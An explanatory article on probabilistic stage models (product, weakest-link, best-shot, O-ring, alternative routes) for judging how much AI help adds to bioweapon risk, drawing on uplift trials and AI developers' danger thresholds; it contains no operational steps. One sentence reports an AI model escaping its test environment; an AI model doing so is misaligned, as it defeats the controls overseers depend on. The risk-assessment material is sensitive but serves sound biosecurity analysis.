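# Weakest-link and binding-constraint models of bioweapon development: judging what AI assistance adds to the risk

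## What a stage model of a biological attack is for

A stage model of a biological attack is a method of risk assessment in which an analyst splits an attack into the steps an attacker would have to complete, estimates the attacker's chance at each step, and combines the estimates into a chance that the whole attack succeeds. Engineers developed this sort of quantitative assessment for technical systems, and analysts have since applied it to aircraft bombs and nuclear terrorism, as Righetti recounts in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Stage models have a new use now that the companies building large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests measure what an AI system can do, but governments and companies want to know how much more likely an attack becomes, and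 a stage model is a way to estimate that from the test results.

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Cybersecurity analysts can check their estimates against a huge record of successful and failed intrusions, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the base rate of success for sophisticated modern biological attacks at effectively zero. The numbers in a stage model are therefore structured expert judgements that nobody can validate against outcomes. The model is still useful for showing which judgements a conclusion depends on.

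A stage model is particularly useful when people agree on an experiment's results but disagree about what they imply for the risk of an attack. For example, a careful experiment might find that AI helps people with laboratory work only a little on average. One reader might conclude that AI adds little to the risk. Another might reply that most people in the experiment were never going to succeed anyway, and that the danger lies with the rare person who was already close. Both may have read the experiment correctly, but they disagree about what prevents attackers from succeeding, which the experiment did not measure.

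### Stages and what blocks them

A stage is a step that must succeed for the attack to succeed. Four broad stages are enough for most purposes: planning, acquisition, laboratory work and delivery. Where one stage ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convenience. Anterola and colleagues use six stages, and the OpenAI scheme they started from has five.

Each stage has a conditional probability. For laboratory work, this is the chance that an actor gets through the stage given that it has already got through planning and acquisition. Suppose 100 groups have a finished plan, 20 of them get through acquisition, and 5 of those 20 then get through laboratory work. The stage probability for laboratory work is 5 in 20, or 25%. An analyst who wrote down 5% instead would be counting the failures at acquisition twice. The condition also matters because the groups that get through the early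 stages are probably more capable than the ones that dropped out, so their chances later on are better than those of a group picked at random from the start.

Some stages are hard mainly because the actor lacks information, and others because the actor lacks money, materials or premises. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. A theatre student who has read every biology textbook still cannot do a biologist's bench work. Whether AI can supply tacit knowledge is disputed. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, suggested to the publication Transformer that some of it may be many scattered pieces of information that no human can hold in mind without years of experience. A language model can hold them, so if he is right, this part of the barrier is easier to overcome than it looks.

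The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the stage where improvement would most raise an actor's chance of success. It depends on the actor as much as on the attack. A group with money and premises but no trained staff is limited by laboratory work, while a skilled biologist working alone may be limited by a different stage.

### Uplift, in ratios and in percentage points

Uplift is the improvement AI makes over what the actor could do without it. Researchers measure it by giving the same tasks to two groups of people with similar backgrounds, one with an AI model and the other with only the internet, and comparing their results. The internet-only group is essential because much of the relevant information was public before chatbots existed, and early sceptics argued that a malicious person could learn nothing from a chatbot that they could not find with a search engine.

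Such a trial measures average uplift, which is the uplift across a whole group of people, whatever limits each of them. In early 2026 the non-profit Active Site published a trial of this design with 153 novices, in which AI made no significant difference. The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a good deal since, but the question of what a small average implies will recur with every new trial.

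Analysts report uplift as either a ratio or a difference, and the choice can make the same change sound large or negligible. If AI raises someone's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the chance has grown tenfold, or by 0.9 of a percentage point.

Righetti's own assumptions contain almost exactly this case. Righetti imagines a future AI system that coaches people through laboratory work and operational planning. Among people with neither a doctorate in laboratory biology nor a science degree, the share able to do the laboratory work rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. Among people with the doctorate it rises from about 20% to about 40%, which is only a doubling but amounts to 20 points. In a trial with 75 people in each group, the second change would show up as roughly 30 successes against 15. The first would show up as perhaps one success against none, and no statistician would make anything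 of it. Yet Righetti puts the first population at some 200 million and the second at about 150,000, so the invisible change adds around 1.8 million capable people and the visible one about 30,000. (Being able to do something is a long way from trying it, and Righetti assumes that the untrained are much less likely to try.)

Righetti's final estimate is that, without new safeguards, such a system would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. This is nearly a sevenfold increase, but less than one percentage point. Because an epidemic could kill millions, Righetti estimates that the increase amounts to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year (probability multiplied by deaths). The 90% range for the 1.0% figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%. The change in percentage points multiplied by the harm is more useful for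 deciding how much a safeguard is worth, because ten times a negligible risk may still be negligible. A ratio better shows that AI has made a difference for people whose chance of success was near zero.

Published proposals for danger thresholds use different units. Righetti's would require a trial in which an additional 10% of science graduates complete a demanding laboratory task. Anterola and colleagues sketch one based on a ratio, such as a doubling of the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The two apply to different quantities, so they are not directly comparable, but a rise from 0.1% to 1% would easily meet a threshold of doubling and fall far short of a threshold of ten percentage points.

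### Who the attacker is

An actor type is a class of possible attackers with similar skills and resources, such as novices, trained biologists, groups or states. Righetti divides individuals by education, as described above. Anterola and colleagues use four tiers: a novice with a basic scientific education, someone with master's-level training, a team of experts with laboratory access, and a state programme.

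The types matter because AI could add to the danger in two ways. It could help many people do what experts already know how to do, or it could extend what the most skilled people can do. Chatbots have mostly raised the first worry. The second applies more to biological design tools, specialised AI programs that predict or design the structure of biological molecules and that a layperson would struggle to use. This division is becoming less clear as general AI agents learn to operate the specialised tools for users.

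Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that "could support" the development of biological weapons. That wording leaves open what the scientists intended, but the case involved trained people, which shows why a trial with novices cannot represent every type of actor.

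### Two readings of a small average

Some people think that removing a single obstacle can be decisive. The skill to carry out a biological attack and the wish to do so rarely occur in the same person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a powerful AI system could give malicious but otherwise average people the skill they lack, and that among enough of them someone will eventually use it. The argument is stronger for a trained person who can manage every stage but one, because help with that stage turns failure into success, however little it does for everyone else. On this view, the average effect on a group of novices is almost irrelevant, because it hides the effect on the few people who matter.

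Others answer that hardly anyone lacks only one of the things an attack requires. A would-be attacker who lacks laboratory skill will probably also lack materials, a place to work and a workable means of delivery, so AI that solves one of these problems leaves the others unsolved. Anterola and colleagues argue that AI helps most at stages where the barrier is information, while later stages depend on physical resources and tacit knowledge, so even very large gains in planning may barely change the overall chance of success. They don't expect this to last, because they think design tools and laboratory automation are already lowering the later barriers. Supporters can also point out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, since it may only show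 that very few biologists want to attack anyone.

Simple arithmetic shows how both sides can accept the same trial. One hypothetical actor has an 80% chance of success at each of three stages and a 5% chance at laboratory work. If the analyst multiplies the stage probabilities, the simplest way of combining them, this actor succeeds about 2.6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at laboratory work to 80%, the overall figure becomes 41%. A second actor has an 80% chance at planning and 5% at each of the other three stages, and succeeds about 0.01% of the time. The same help with laboratory work raises that to 0.16%. Both actors become sixteen times as likely to succeed, but the first gains 38 percentage points and the second about 0.15.

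In a group of two actors of the first kind and 98 of the second, the average chance of success rises by about 0.9 percentage points, and more than four-fifths of that rise comes from the first two. Whether a small average rise is reassuring therefore depends on how many actors of the first kind exist and whether any of them would attack. The trial was not designed to find out either.

### How AI developers word their thresholds

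A company that publishes a danger threshold, meaning a level of AI capability that calls for stronger safeguards, must decide whom the AI would be helping and with what, whether or not it builds a stage model. The table paraphrases the biological parts of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and of the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026. The row for Google DeepMind is based on the company's September 2025 framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

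| Developer and level | Whom the AI helps | What the AI does | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Helps them significantly to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None in the wording |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
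| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Gives them meaningful help to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop a dangerous novel threat, or does the technical work unaided | None in the wording |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Gives uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None in the wording |

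OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework for reasons involving cybersecurity and an AI model that had escaped its test environment, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was still using the two biological levels in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered tests for both. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

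The three companies' lower thresholds are similar, since all concern someone without much expertise or money. Of the upper thresholds, Anthropic's identifies a bottleneck most explicitly. It concerns AI that can replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. The team Anthropic describes might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but without such AI it would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Anthropic is therefore treating specialist expertise as the team's binding constraint.

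Anthropic adopted this wording to replace a looser one. Its earlier upper threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as teams with expert backing. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company acknowledged that many models already gave such help on a literal reading, and that this reading did not match the risk it cared about. It revised the threshold the following month, to track the threat model better (Anthropic, 2026). A model can significantly help a team that still fails for some other reason, whereas replacing the one person the team cannot find is much closer to removing its last obstacle.

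The wordings also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's High level covers creating a threat and does not mention delivery, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold includes deployment. An AI system that helped novices complete the laboratory work but gave them no help afterwards would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which such a system would barely increase if the novices then failed at delivery.

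## Choosing how the stages combine

If a novice gets stuck at delivery, how much that matters depends on how the stages combine. The same AI help with laboratory work can multiply an attacker's chance of success under one rule and leave it unchanged under another, so an analyst has to pick a rule before putting in any numbers. Most of the candidate rules come from economics, where people have long studied how one bad component affects a whole product.

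The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical group that has a 90% chance of succeeding at planning, 50% at acquisition, 10% at laboratory work and 40% at delivery.

### Multiplying the stages

In the product model, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the stage probabilities in order. For the invented group, P is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

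The product model doesn't require the stages to be independent, as coin tosses are, because each stage's probability is already conditional on success at the earlier stages. Of 1,000 groups like this one, 900 would finish planning, 450 of those would get through acquisition, 45 would then manage the laboratory work and 18 would complete delivery. The overall probability of success is therefore 1.8%, however the stages are related. As Anterola and colleagues point out, this is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact.

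Doubling the probability of any stage doubles P, because P is the product of the stage probabilities. Raising laboratory work from 10% to 20% increases P to 3.6%, and so does raising delivery from 40% to 80%. A given proportional improvement therefore has the same effect on P whichever stage AI helps with.

The stages differ in how far they can improve. If AI raised the probability of success at stage i from pᵢ to 1, P would grow by a factor of 1/pᵢ.

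| Stage | Chance now | Factor if AI made the stage certain (1/pᵢ) | New chance of overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 90% | 1.1 | 2.0% |
| Acquisition | 50% | 2 | 3.6% |
| Laboratory work | 10% | 10 | 18% |
| Delivery | 40% | 2.5 | 4.5% |

The weakest stage is the binding constraint because it has the most room for gain. A small improvement there also raises P more than an improvement of the same number of percentage points at any other stage. Five extra points at laboratory work raise P from 1.8% to 2.7%, while five extra points at planning raise it only to 1.9%.

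Since no probability exceeds 1, P can never be higher than the lowest stage probability. Anterola and colleagues mean this ceiling when they describe success as bounded by the most binding stage. Without help at laboratory work, the invented group's chance of success can't exceed 10%. AI that perfected the other three stages would raise that chance from 1.8% to 10%, more than fivefold, even with no improvement in laboratory work.

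Improvements at several stages multiply as well. Doubling either laboratory work or delivery alone adds 1.8 percentage points. Doubling both multiplies P by four and adds 5.4 points, 50% more than the two separate gains combined. A company that estimated the gain from each stage separately and added them up would therefore underestimate how much its AI system could help an attacker who used it throughout.

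Risk modellers already use a step-by-step structure for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks. They split each attack into steps and combined its chance of success with the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the damage from a successful attack. All four quantities contributed to the extra risk they estimated, so even a perfect estimate of P would not be enough to calculate that risk.

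### When only the worst stage counts

Farmers know a harsher rule as Liebig's law of the minimum, after the nineteenth-century German chemist who popularised it. The scarcest nutrient limits a crop's growth, and adding more of any other nutrient does nothing. Economists later applied the idea to public goods that depend on many people's contributions. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, correcting a diagram in a paper of 1983, writes the rule as

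X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the amount available to everyone. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the same rule to computer systems and compares it to a city wall of uneven height, where the city's safety depends on the lowest point.

In a weakest-link model of an attack, every stage has a threshold of skill or resources, and the actor succeeds only by clearing all of them. Help with one stage does not change the outcome if the actor can already manage that stage, if the help is too small to reach the threshold, or if the actor also falls short at another stage. But when an actor misses exactly one threshold, enough help at that stage raises the chance of success from zero to one. In this model, resolving the dispute over small average uplift depends on how many thresholds a typical attacker misses.

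A softer version keeps the probabilities and sets P equal to the smallest of them. It gives the invented group a quite different chance of success than the product model does.

| Help from AI | Product of the stages | Lowest stage only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 10% |
| Planning made certain | 2.0% | 10% |
| Laboratory work raised to 90% | 16% | 40% |
| Laboratory work and delivery raised to 90% | 36% | 50% |

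Help with laboratory work multiplies the group's chance by nine in the product model but by only four in the weakest-link model, because delivery, at 40%, becomes the new bottleneck. The weakest-link figures are still higher in every row, so that model gives a higher estimate of the danger even before AI helps. This softer version of the model is reassuring only about help with stages other than the bottleneck, although people tend to cite weakest links to argue that AI adds little.

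The softer version is correct when a single underlying ability decides every stage. If laboratory work is the hardest stage and 10% of groups can do it, those same groups can do everything else, so the overall probability is 10%. Each percentage must then be the share of all groups that could complete that stage taken alone. Converting these into probabilities conditional on success at the earlier stages gives 90% for planning, 56% for acquisition, 20% for laboratory work and 100% for delivery, and these multiply to 10% as well. The strict version is also a case of the product model, one in which every stage probability is either 0 or 1. An analyst who chooses a weakest-link model is therefore making a claim about the stage probabilities and needs evidence for it.

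Economists also use rules that lie between multiplying and taking the minimum. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, presents one that the economists Jones and Tonetti applied to economic growth. It depends on a number, σ, for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 only the scarcest input counts, and at σ = 1 the inputs multiply. If AI made people infinitely productive at a task that accounts for a share s of costs, output would grow by a factor of

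(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. With σ at one half, infinitely productive software work would raise GDP by only about 2%, but with σ at 0.9 the same formula gives about 20%. An attack has no obvious cost shares, so a risk assessor can't apply the formula directly, but the example shows how much a conclusion can depend on a number that nobody has measured well. Autor makes a similar point about other economists' model of explosive AI-driven growth, which sets σ at 1 within each sector and so "eliminates bottlenecks by construction".

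### Teams and the best-shot rule

In Hirshleifer's best-shot case, only the largest contribution matters, so X = max xᵢ. Varian illustrates this with a city that has several walls, where only the highest counts. The rule describes a team that gives a stage to its strongest member.

Suppose one person has a 90% chance of succeeding at planning and a 10% chance at laboratory work, while another has 20% and 70%. If those were the only two stages, the first person would succeed alone 9% of the time and the second 14%. If they worked together and each took the stage they are better at, they would succeed 63% of the time. The pair's chance at each stage is that of its more capable member, as in the best-shot rule, and the chances for the two stages are still multiplied, as in the product model.

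An AI system that could bring anyone up to a 50% chance of succeeding at laboratory work would raise the planner, working alone, from 9% to 45%. The pair would gain nothing, because their laboratory worker is already better than that. This is a simplification, since an AI system that can't replace a skilled person may still save them time or catch their mistakes. But it shows why a system's value to a team depends on the skills the team already has.

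Varian finds that adding people makes a system more reliable when their efforts add up, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest of them. A team of attackers may face both effects. Another member raises the chance that somebody is good at a given stage, but secrecy depends on the least discreet member. AI that supplied a missing skill could give a team the benefit of another member without the added risk of a leak. This is an inference from Varian's result, which concerns system reliability in general.

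### The O-ring model

In the product model a stage either succeeds or fails, but people can also do a stage badly and carry on with a poor result. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, allowed for this in a model of production named after the seals that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger. Expected output is

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the product in brackets. Each q is the quality of the work on one task, meaning the share of the product's full value that survives it on average. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time and is otherwise perfect, or one whose work always costs it 5% of its value.

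For an attack, capital and scale matter less than the product of the qualities at each stage. An actor with a quality of 0.8 at each of five stages achieves 0.8⁵, or 0.33, of the full result. With 0.9 at each stage, the actor achieves 0.59. Improving every stage by one-eighth therefore raises the result by 80%, whereas under a weakest-link rule it would raise the result by only one-eighth. An AI system that makes people slightly better at everything may therefore matter more than its scores on separate tests suggest.

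Skills complement each other in this model, because a mistake at any stage wastes good work at the others. Raising one of the five stages from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 4 percentage points to the result if the other four are at 0.8, and between 6 and 7 points if they are at 0.9. Kremer uses this to explain why skilled workers group together. Suppose two firms need two workers each, and two of the four workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5. If workers of equal quality are paired, the firms produce 0.81 and 0.25, a total of 1.06. If each firm has one worker of each quality, both produce 0.45, a total of 0.90. The firm that already has a skilled worker gains most from hiring another, so it offers the higher wage.

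Attackers can't advertise for staff, so they probably don't sort themselves this neatly, but complementary skills still matter. If an AI system brings all its users to the same standard at one stage, then among those who were equally bad at that stage, the ones who are good at every other stage gain the most.

Kremer also calculates that if every worker's quality at two tasks halves, output falls by 75%. The reward for getting better at any other task falls by the same proportion, so people put less effort into learning those tasks. Something similar may be true of attackers, whom Kremer does not discuss. A group that knows it can't do the laboratory work has little reason to become good at delivery. Its weakness at delivery would then be partly due to neglect and might shrink once AI had dealt with the laboratory work, which an analyst who held the other stages fixed would miss.

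In Kremer's model, quantity can't replace quality. Two mediocre chefs can't do the work of a good one, and by the same reasoning a dozen novices may not be able to do the work of a specialist. Kremer allows for exceptions, such as a backup worker who steps in when the first one fails at a critical task. Pairing the most skilled worker with the least skilled can then be best, because a backup adds little when the first worker rarely fails.

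The number of tasks depends partly on how the work is described. Kremer's example is a waiter, whose work could count as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three with about 0.99 each. The product is the same either way, but for an attack the choice can change which stage looks weakest. If an analyst splits the invented group's laboratory work into three equal steps, each has a probability of about 46%, and delivery, at 40%, becomes the least likely step to succeed, even though the group hasn't changed. Before applying the 1/pᵢ result, an analyst should therefore ask which steps a particular kind of AI help would cover, and treat those steps as one.

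### When AI frees up time

The analysis so far assumes that help with one stage doesn't change how well the actor performs the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop that assumption for ordinary jobs. Their worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism. One example in Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* is a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation.

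The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the set-up. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, so each task gets h/n hours and has a quality of a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. A machine then takes over k tasks and does each with quality θ. The worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k tasks, and the quality of each rises to a × h/(n − k). Output goes up if

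θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (a × h/n)ⁿ

An actor with a 60% chance at each of four stages succeeds about 13% of the time. If an AI system takes over one stage and also has a 60% chance, overall success stays the same in the plain product model. With the focus mechanism, the actor has a third more time for each of the other three stages, their probabilities rise to 80%, and overall success rises to 31%. Even a much less capable AI system would not lower the actor's overall chance, as long as it succeeded at its stage at least about a quarter of the time.

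Gans and Goldfarb offer no evidence about attackers, so this application is an inference. It is most plausible for someone working alone whose results depend on care and practice. Extra hours may not help at a stage that depends on materials or premises. The formula also assumes that quality keeps rising with time spent, which overstates the benefit for anyone who has stopped improving. An attacker without a deadline might use the saved time to finish sooner instead of doing better work.

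Two other findings from this research may apply to bioweapon development. First, adoption can come in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. Automating one task changes the value of automating the next, so a firm may wait and adopt several tools together. Similarly, a person who would give up at the second of two obstacles might not start until AI could help with both. Second, Gans and Goldfarb criticise indices that average how much of each task in a job AI can do, because an average doesn't show where the bottlenecks are. A biological test score averaged over planning, laboratory work and delivery has the same problem.

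Whether the steps that AI can do are consecutive may also matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm with a minimum-type rule, in which a run of consecutive steps can go to AI as a single chain. The gains depend on both the number of AI-suitable steps and how they cluster. A firm may do best by giving AI a step that people do better, if that step belongs to such a chain. In the paper's workplace data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. If attackers work in a similar way, help with several consecutive steps would be more useful to them than help with the same number scattered across the stages.

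### More than one way through a stage

The product model requires every stage to succeed, but a stage can have alternative routes, any one of which is enough. If the routes have success probabilities a and b, and failure on one doesn't make failure on the other more likely, the actor fails at the stage only by failing on both. The stage probability is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a at 20% and b at 30%, the chance of failing on both routes is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so p is 44%. An analyst who considered only the better route would estimate 30%. Anterola and colleagues use the formula for cyberattacks, where an intruder can enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. In their biological model, they apply it to acquisition and delivery.

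Treating such a stage as a single route understates the chance of success, and the errors multiply across stages. Suppose the invented group's 50% at acquisition and 40% at delivery each describe one route, and each stage has a second, equally good route. The chance of success is then 75% at acquisition and 64% at delivery. Overall success rises from 1.8% to 4.3%, with no change in the group's skill.

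Routes are substitutes, whereas stages are complements. If AI raises one route's chance of success from 20% to 60% and there is no other route, the stage's chance of success rises by 40 percentage points. If the actor already has another route that works 80% of the time, the stage's chance rises by only 8 points, from 84% to 92%. For the same reason, a safeguard that closes one route achieves less when the actor still has another.

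The formula also covers repeated attempts along the same route. Someone with a 10% chance on each of five independent tries has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters more for stages that an actor can easily repeat than for a stage where failure uses up the product of all the earlier ones. Kremer finds that when tasks come in sequence, the best workers belong at the later ones, because failure there wastes more earlier work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure, while Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

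The routes are rarely fully independent. A person who fails on one because of poor laboratory skills may fail on the other for the same reason. In the extreme case, everyone who can succeed on the worse route can also succeed on the better one. The worse route then adds nothing, and p is the larger of a and b, as under the best-shot rule. The same is true for an actor with the money or time for only one attempt. For the routes at 20% and 30%, a cautious analyst would report a range from 30% to 44%.

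### Matching the rule to the case

Multiplying the stage probabilities is the right starting point, because the product is exact when each probability is conditional on success in the earlier stages. The strict weakest-link model is a good shortcut for a particular actor who lacks something indispensable, such as a place to work, because planning can't make up for it. The model works badly for a whole class of attackers, because some of them will have what others lack. The softer version, which sets P equal to the lowest stage probability, fits cases where one general ability determines success at every stage.

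Within a stage, the best-shot rule suits a team whose members can hand work to whoever is best at it, and the formula for alternative routes suits an actor who can try another route if one fails. The O-ring model is better when the quality of the work affects how much harm an attack does, or when the question is who would work with whom. Gans and Goldfarb's version is worth trying as a sensitivity check for people who are short of time.

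Varian remarks that many systems mix these cases, and an attack probably does too. Suppose that AI raises the invented group's chance of succeeding at laboratory work from 10% to 50%. With one route through each stage, overall success goes from 1.8% to 9%. With two routes through both acquisition and delivery, it goes from 4.3% to 21.6%. Success becomes five times as likely in both cases, but the gain is about 7 percentage points in the first and 17 in the second. An analyst who measured the help with laboratory work perfectly could still misjudge the added danger by more than a factor of two by assuming the wrong number of routes through acquisition and delivery, where the AI system gave no help.

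## Moving from one attacker to a population of attackers

Governments and AI companies have to consider everyone who might attempt an attack, not a single attacker with one set of stage probabilities. In the earlier group of 100 actors, two people accounted for most of a small average rise. How much such people matter in a whole population depends on how many of them there are, which skills tend to occur together in the same person, and who decides to attempt an attack.

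### A thousand would-be attackers

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people all attempt an attack that has three stages: knowledge, laboratory work and operations (everything practical outside the laboratory). Ten of them lack only knowledge. They have a 2% chance of completing that stage and an 80% chance of completing each of the other two. The other 990 have a 30% chance of completing the knowledge stage, but only a 2% chance for laboratory work and 10% for operations. An AI system then raises everyone's chance of completing the knowledge stage to 60%.

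| | The ten who lack only knowledge | The 990 who are weak elsewhere | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per person, without AI | 1.28% | 0.06% | 0.07% on average |
| Chance of success per person, with AI | 38.4% | 0.12% | 0.50% on average |
| Expected successes, without AI | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Expected successes, with AI | 3.84 | 1.19 | 5.03 |
| Ratio | 30 | 2 | 7 |

The average success rate rises by only 0.43 percentage points, but the expected number of successful attacks rises about sevenfold. The ten people, who are 1% of the population, account for 86% of the increase. For almost everyone else, AI doubles the chance of success, but that chance remains negligible.

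The actor-specific uplift, meaning the uplift for one actor or one type of actor, is therefore either thirtyfold or twofold, and nobody in the population has a sevenfold uplift. The sevenfold average weights each group by its share of expected successes without AI, which was 18% for the ten and 82% for the others, and 0.18 × 30 + 0.82 × 2 is about 7. If all thousand people were weighted equally, the average would be only 2.3.

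If researchers ran a trial with 75 of these people in each group, chosen at random, they could expect 0.05 successes without AI and 0.4 with it, so they would most likely see none in either group. If they instead filled both groups with people like the ten, they could expect about 1 success without AI and 29 with it.

The modest average effects that researchers have measured so far are consistent with a population like this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial, in which AI made success at a typical laboratory task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range extending to 2.6. In the invented population, AI doubles the average chance of success at one stage, which is well inside that range, and successful attacks still rise sevenfold. Without the ten, the same doubling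 would only double the number of successful attacks.

The example assumes that AI brings everyone to the same level, which is probably wrong. According to Transformer, AI models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices, partly by flattering them and leaving out details. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Suppose instead that AI raises the ten to 80% at the knowledge stage and the others only to 45%. The average chance at that stage is then 45% instead of 60%, so the AI system looks less helpful, but the expected number of successes is 6.0 instead of 5.0.

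### Why stage averages mislead

Suppose an analyst knows only the average chance of success at each stage. In the invented population, these averages are 29.7% for knowledge, 2.8% for laboratory work and 10.7% for operations. Multiplying them together, and then by 1,000 people, gives 0.88 expected successes without AI, which is not far from the true 0.72. With AI, the same method gives 1.8, but the true figure is 5.0. The averages don't show that people who are good at laboratory work are often good at operations too.

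The chain rule of probability still applies here, but AI changes the conditional probabilities. Without AI, about 12% of the people who get through laboratory work also get through operations. With AI, 30% do. The share rises, even though AI helps nobody with operations, because more of the ten people who are good at operations now reach that stage. An analyst who measured every conditional probability correctly before AI, and then updated only the one for knowledge, would predict 1.5 successes.

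A case with two stages shows what is going wrong. In one population, half the people have chances of 90% and 10% at the two stages, and the other half have 10% and 90%. Call them specialists. In another population, half have 90% at both stages and half have 10% at both. The average at each stage is 50% in both populations, so multiplying the averages gives 25% either way. In fact 9% of the specialists succeed, against 41% of the second population. The general rule for two stages is

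mean of (p × q) = (mean of p) × (mean of q) + covariance of p and q

where p and q are each person's chances at the two stages. The covariance is positive if people who are better at one stage tend to be better at the other, and negative if they tend to be worse. Here it is −0.16 for the specialists and +0.16 for the second population.

Now let AI raise everyone to 90% at the first stage.

| Population | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
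|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9% | 45% | 5 |
| People who are good at both stages or at neither | 41% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Estimate from the stage averages | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |

Both populations have the same average at the assisted stage and receive the same help, but the help multiplies success by five in one and barely changes it in the other. A trial that tested only the first stage would give the same result for both.

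The remedy is to multiply within each type of actor and only then to average:

P = w₁ × (product for type 1) + w₂ × (product for type 2) + …

where each w is that type's share of the population. This works if the people within a type are alike, or if their differences at one stage are unrelated to their differences at the others. Righetti chose education as the basis for the types because most of the debate and the available data concern expertise, but notes that wealth or drive could serve instead. Any one split may be too coarse. The ten and many of the 990 could hold the same degree, and an average for "science graduates" would then hide the ten all over again.

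### How many people lack only one thing

Each specialist lacks only one thing, while people in the second population lack either nothing or everything. How common single gaps are among real attackers depends partly on whether people who have one skill tend to have the others.

The Active Site trial offers some evidence that people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at others, at least in the laboratory. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial's size, they expected 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks. If success at each task were unrelated to success at the others, 13% would complete all three. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between two of the tasks, which raised the figure to 18.8%. The tasks proved harder than expected, and only about 55%, 18% and 12% of the group completed them. If those successes were unrelated, about 1.2%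 of the group, or roughly one person in 76, would have completed all three, but five people did.

Part of this gap comes from the trial's design, because participants had to succeed at the easiest of the three tasks before attempting one of the others. But even for the two hardest tasks, if success at one were unrelated to success at the other, only one or two people would have succeeded at both. The successes therefore clustered in the same people. Five is a small number, though, and some of the clustering may reflect attendance, since the 12 people in this group who left early or missed too many sessions were counted as failing every task.

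General ability may also explain some of it. On one task, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of success, while prior experience in biology made no measurable difference. Righetti makes a similar point about surgeons. If each of 14 difficult steps carries a 3% risk of error, multiplying the chances of success at each step gives a 65% chance of completing them all. But a surgeon who has already succeeded ten times is probably better than average, so the true chance should be higher.

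All of this concerns technical work, and the correlation between laboratory skill and operations could be quite different. Several experts and forecasters who reviewed a draft of Righetti's report thought this correlation was strongly positive. Righetti therefore raised the estimate for operations, but added that the adjustment would be mistaken if laboratory success were mostly luck. A skilled person may also lack money and premises, and AI would do little to provide either.

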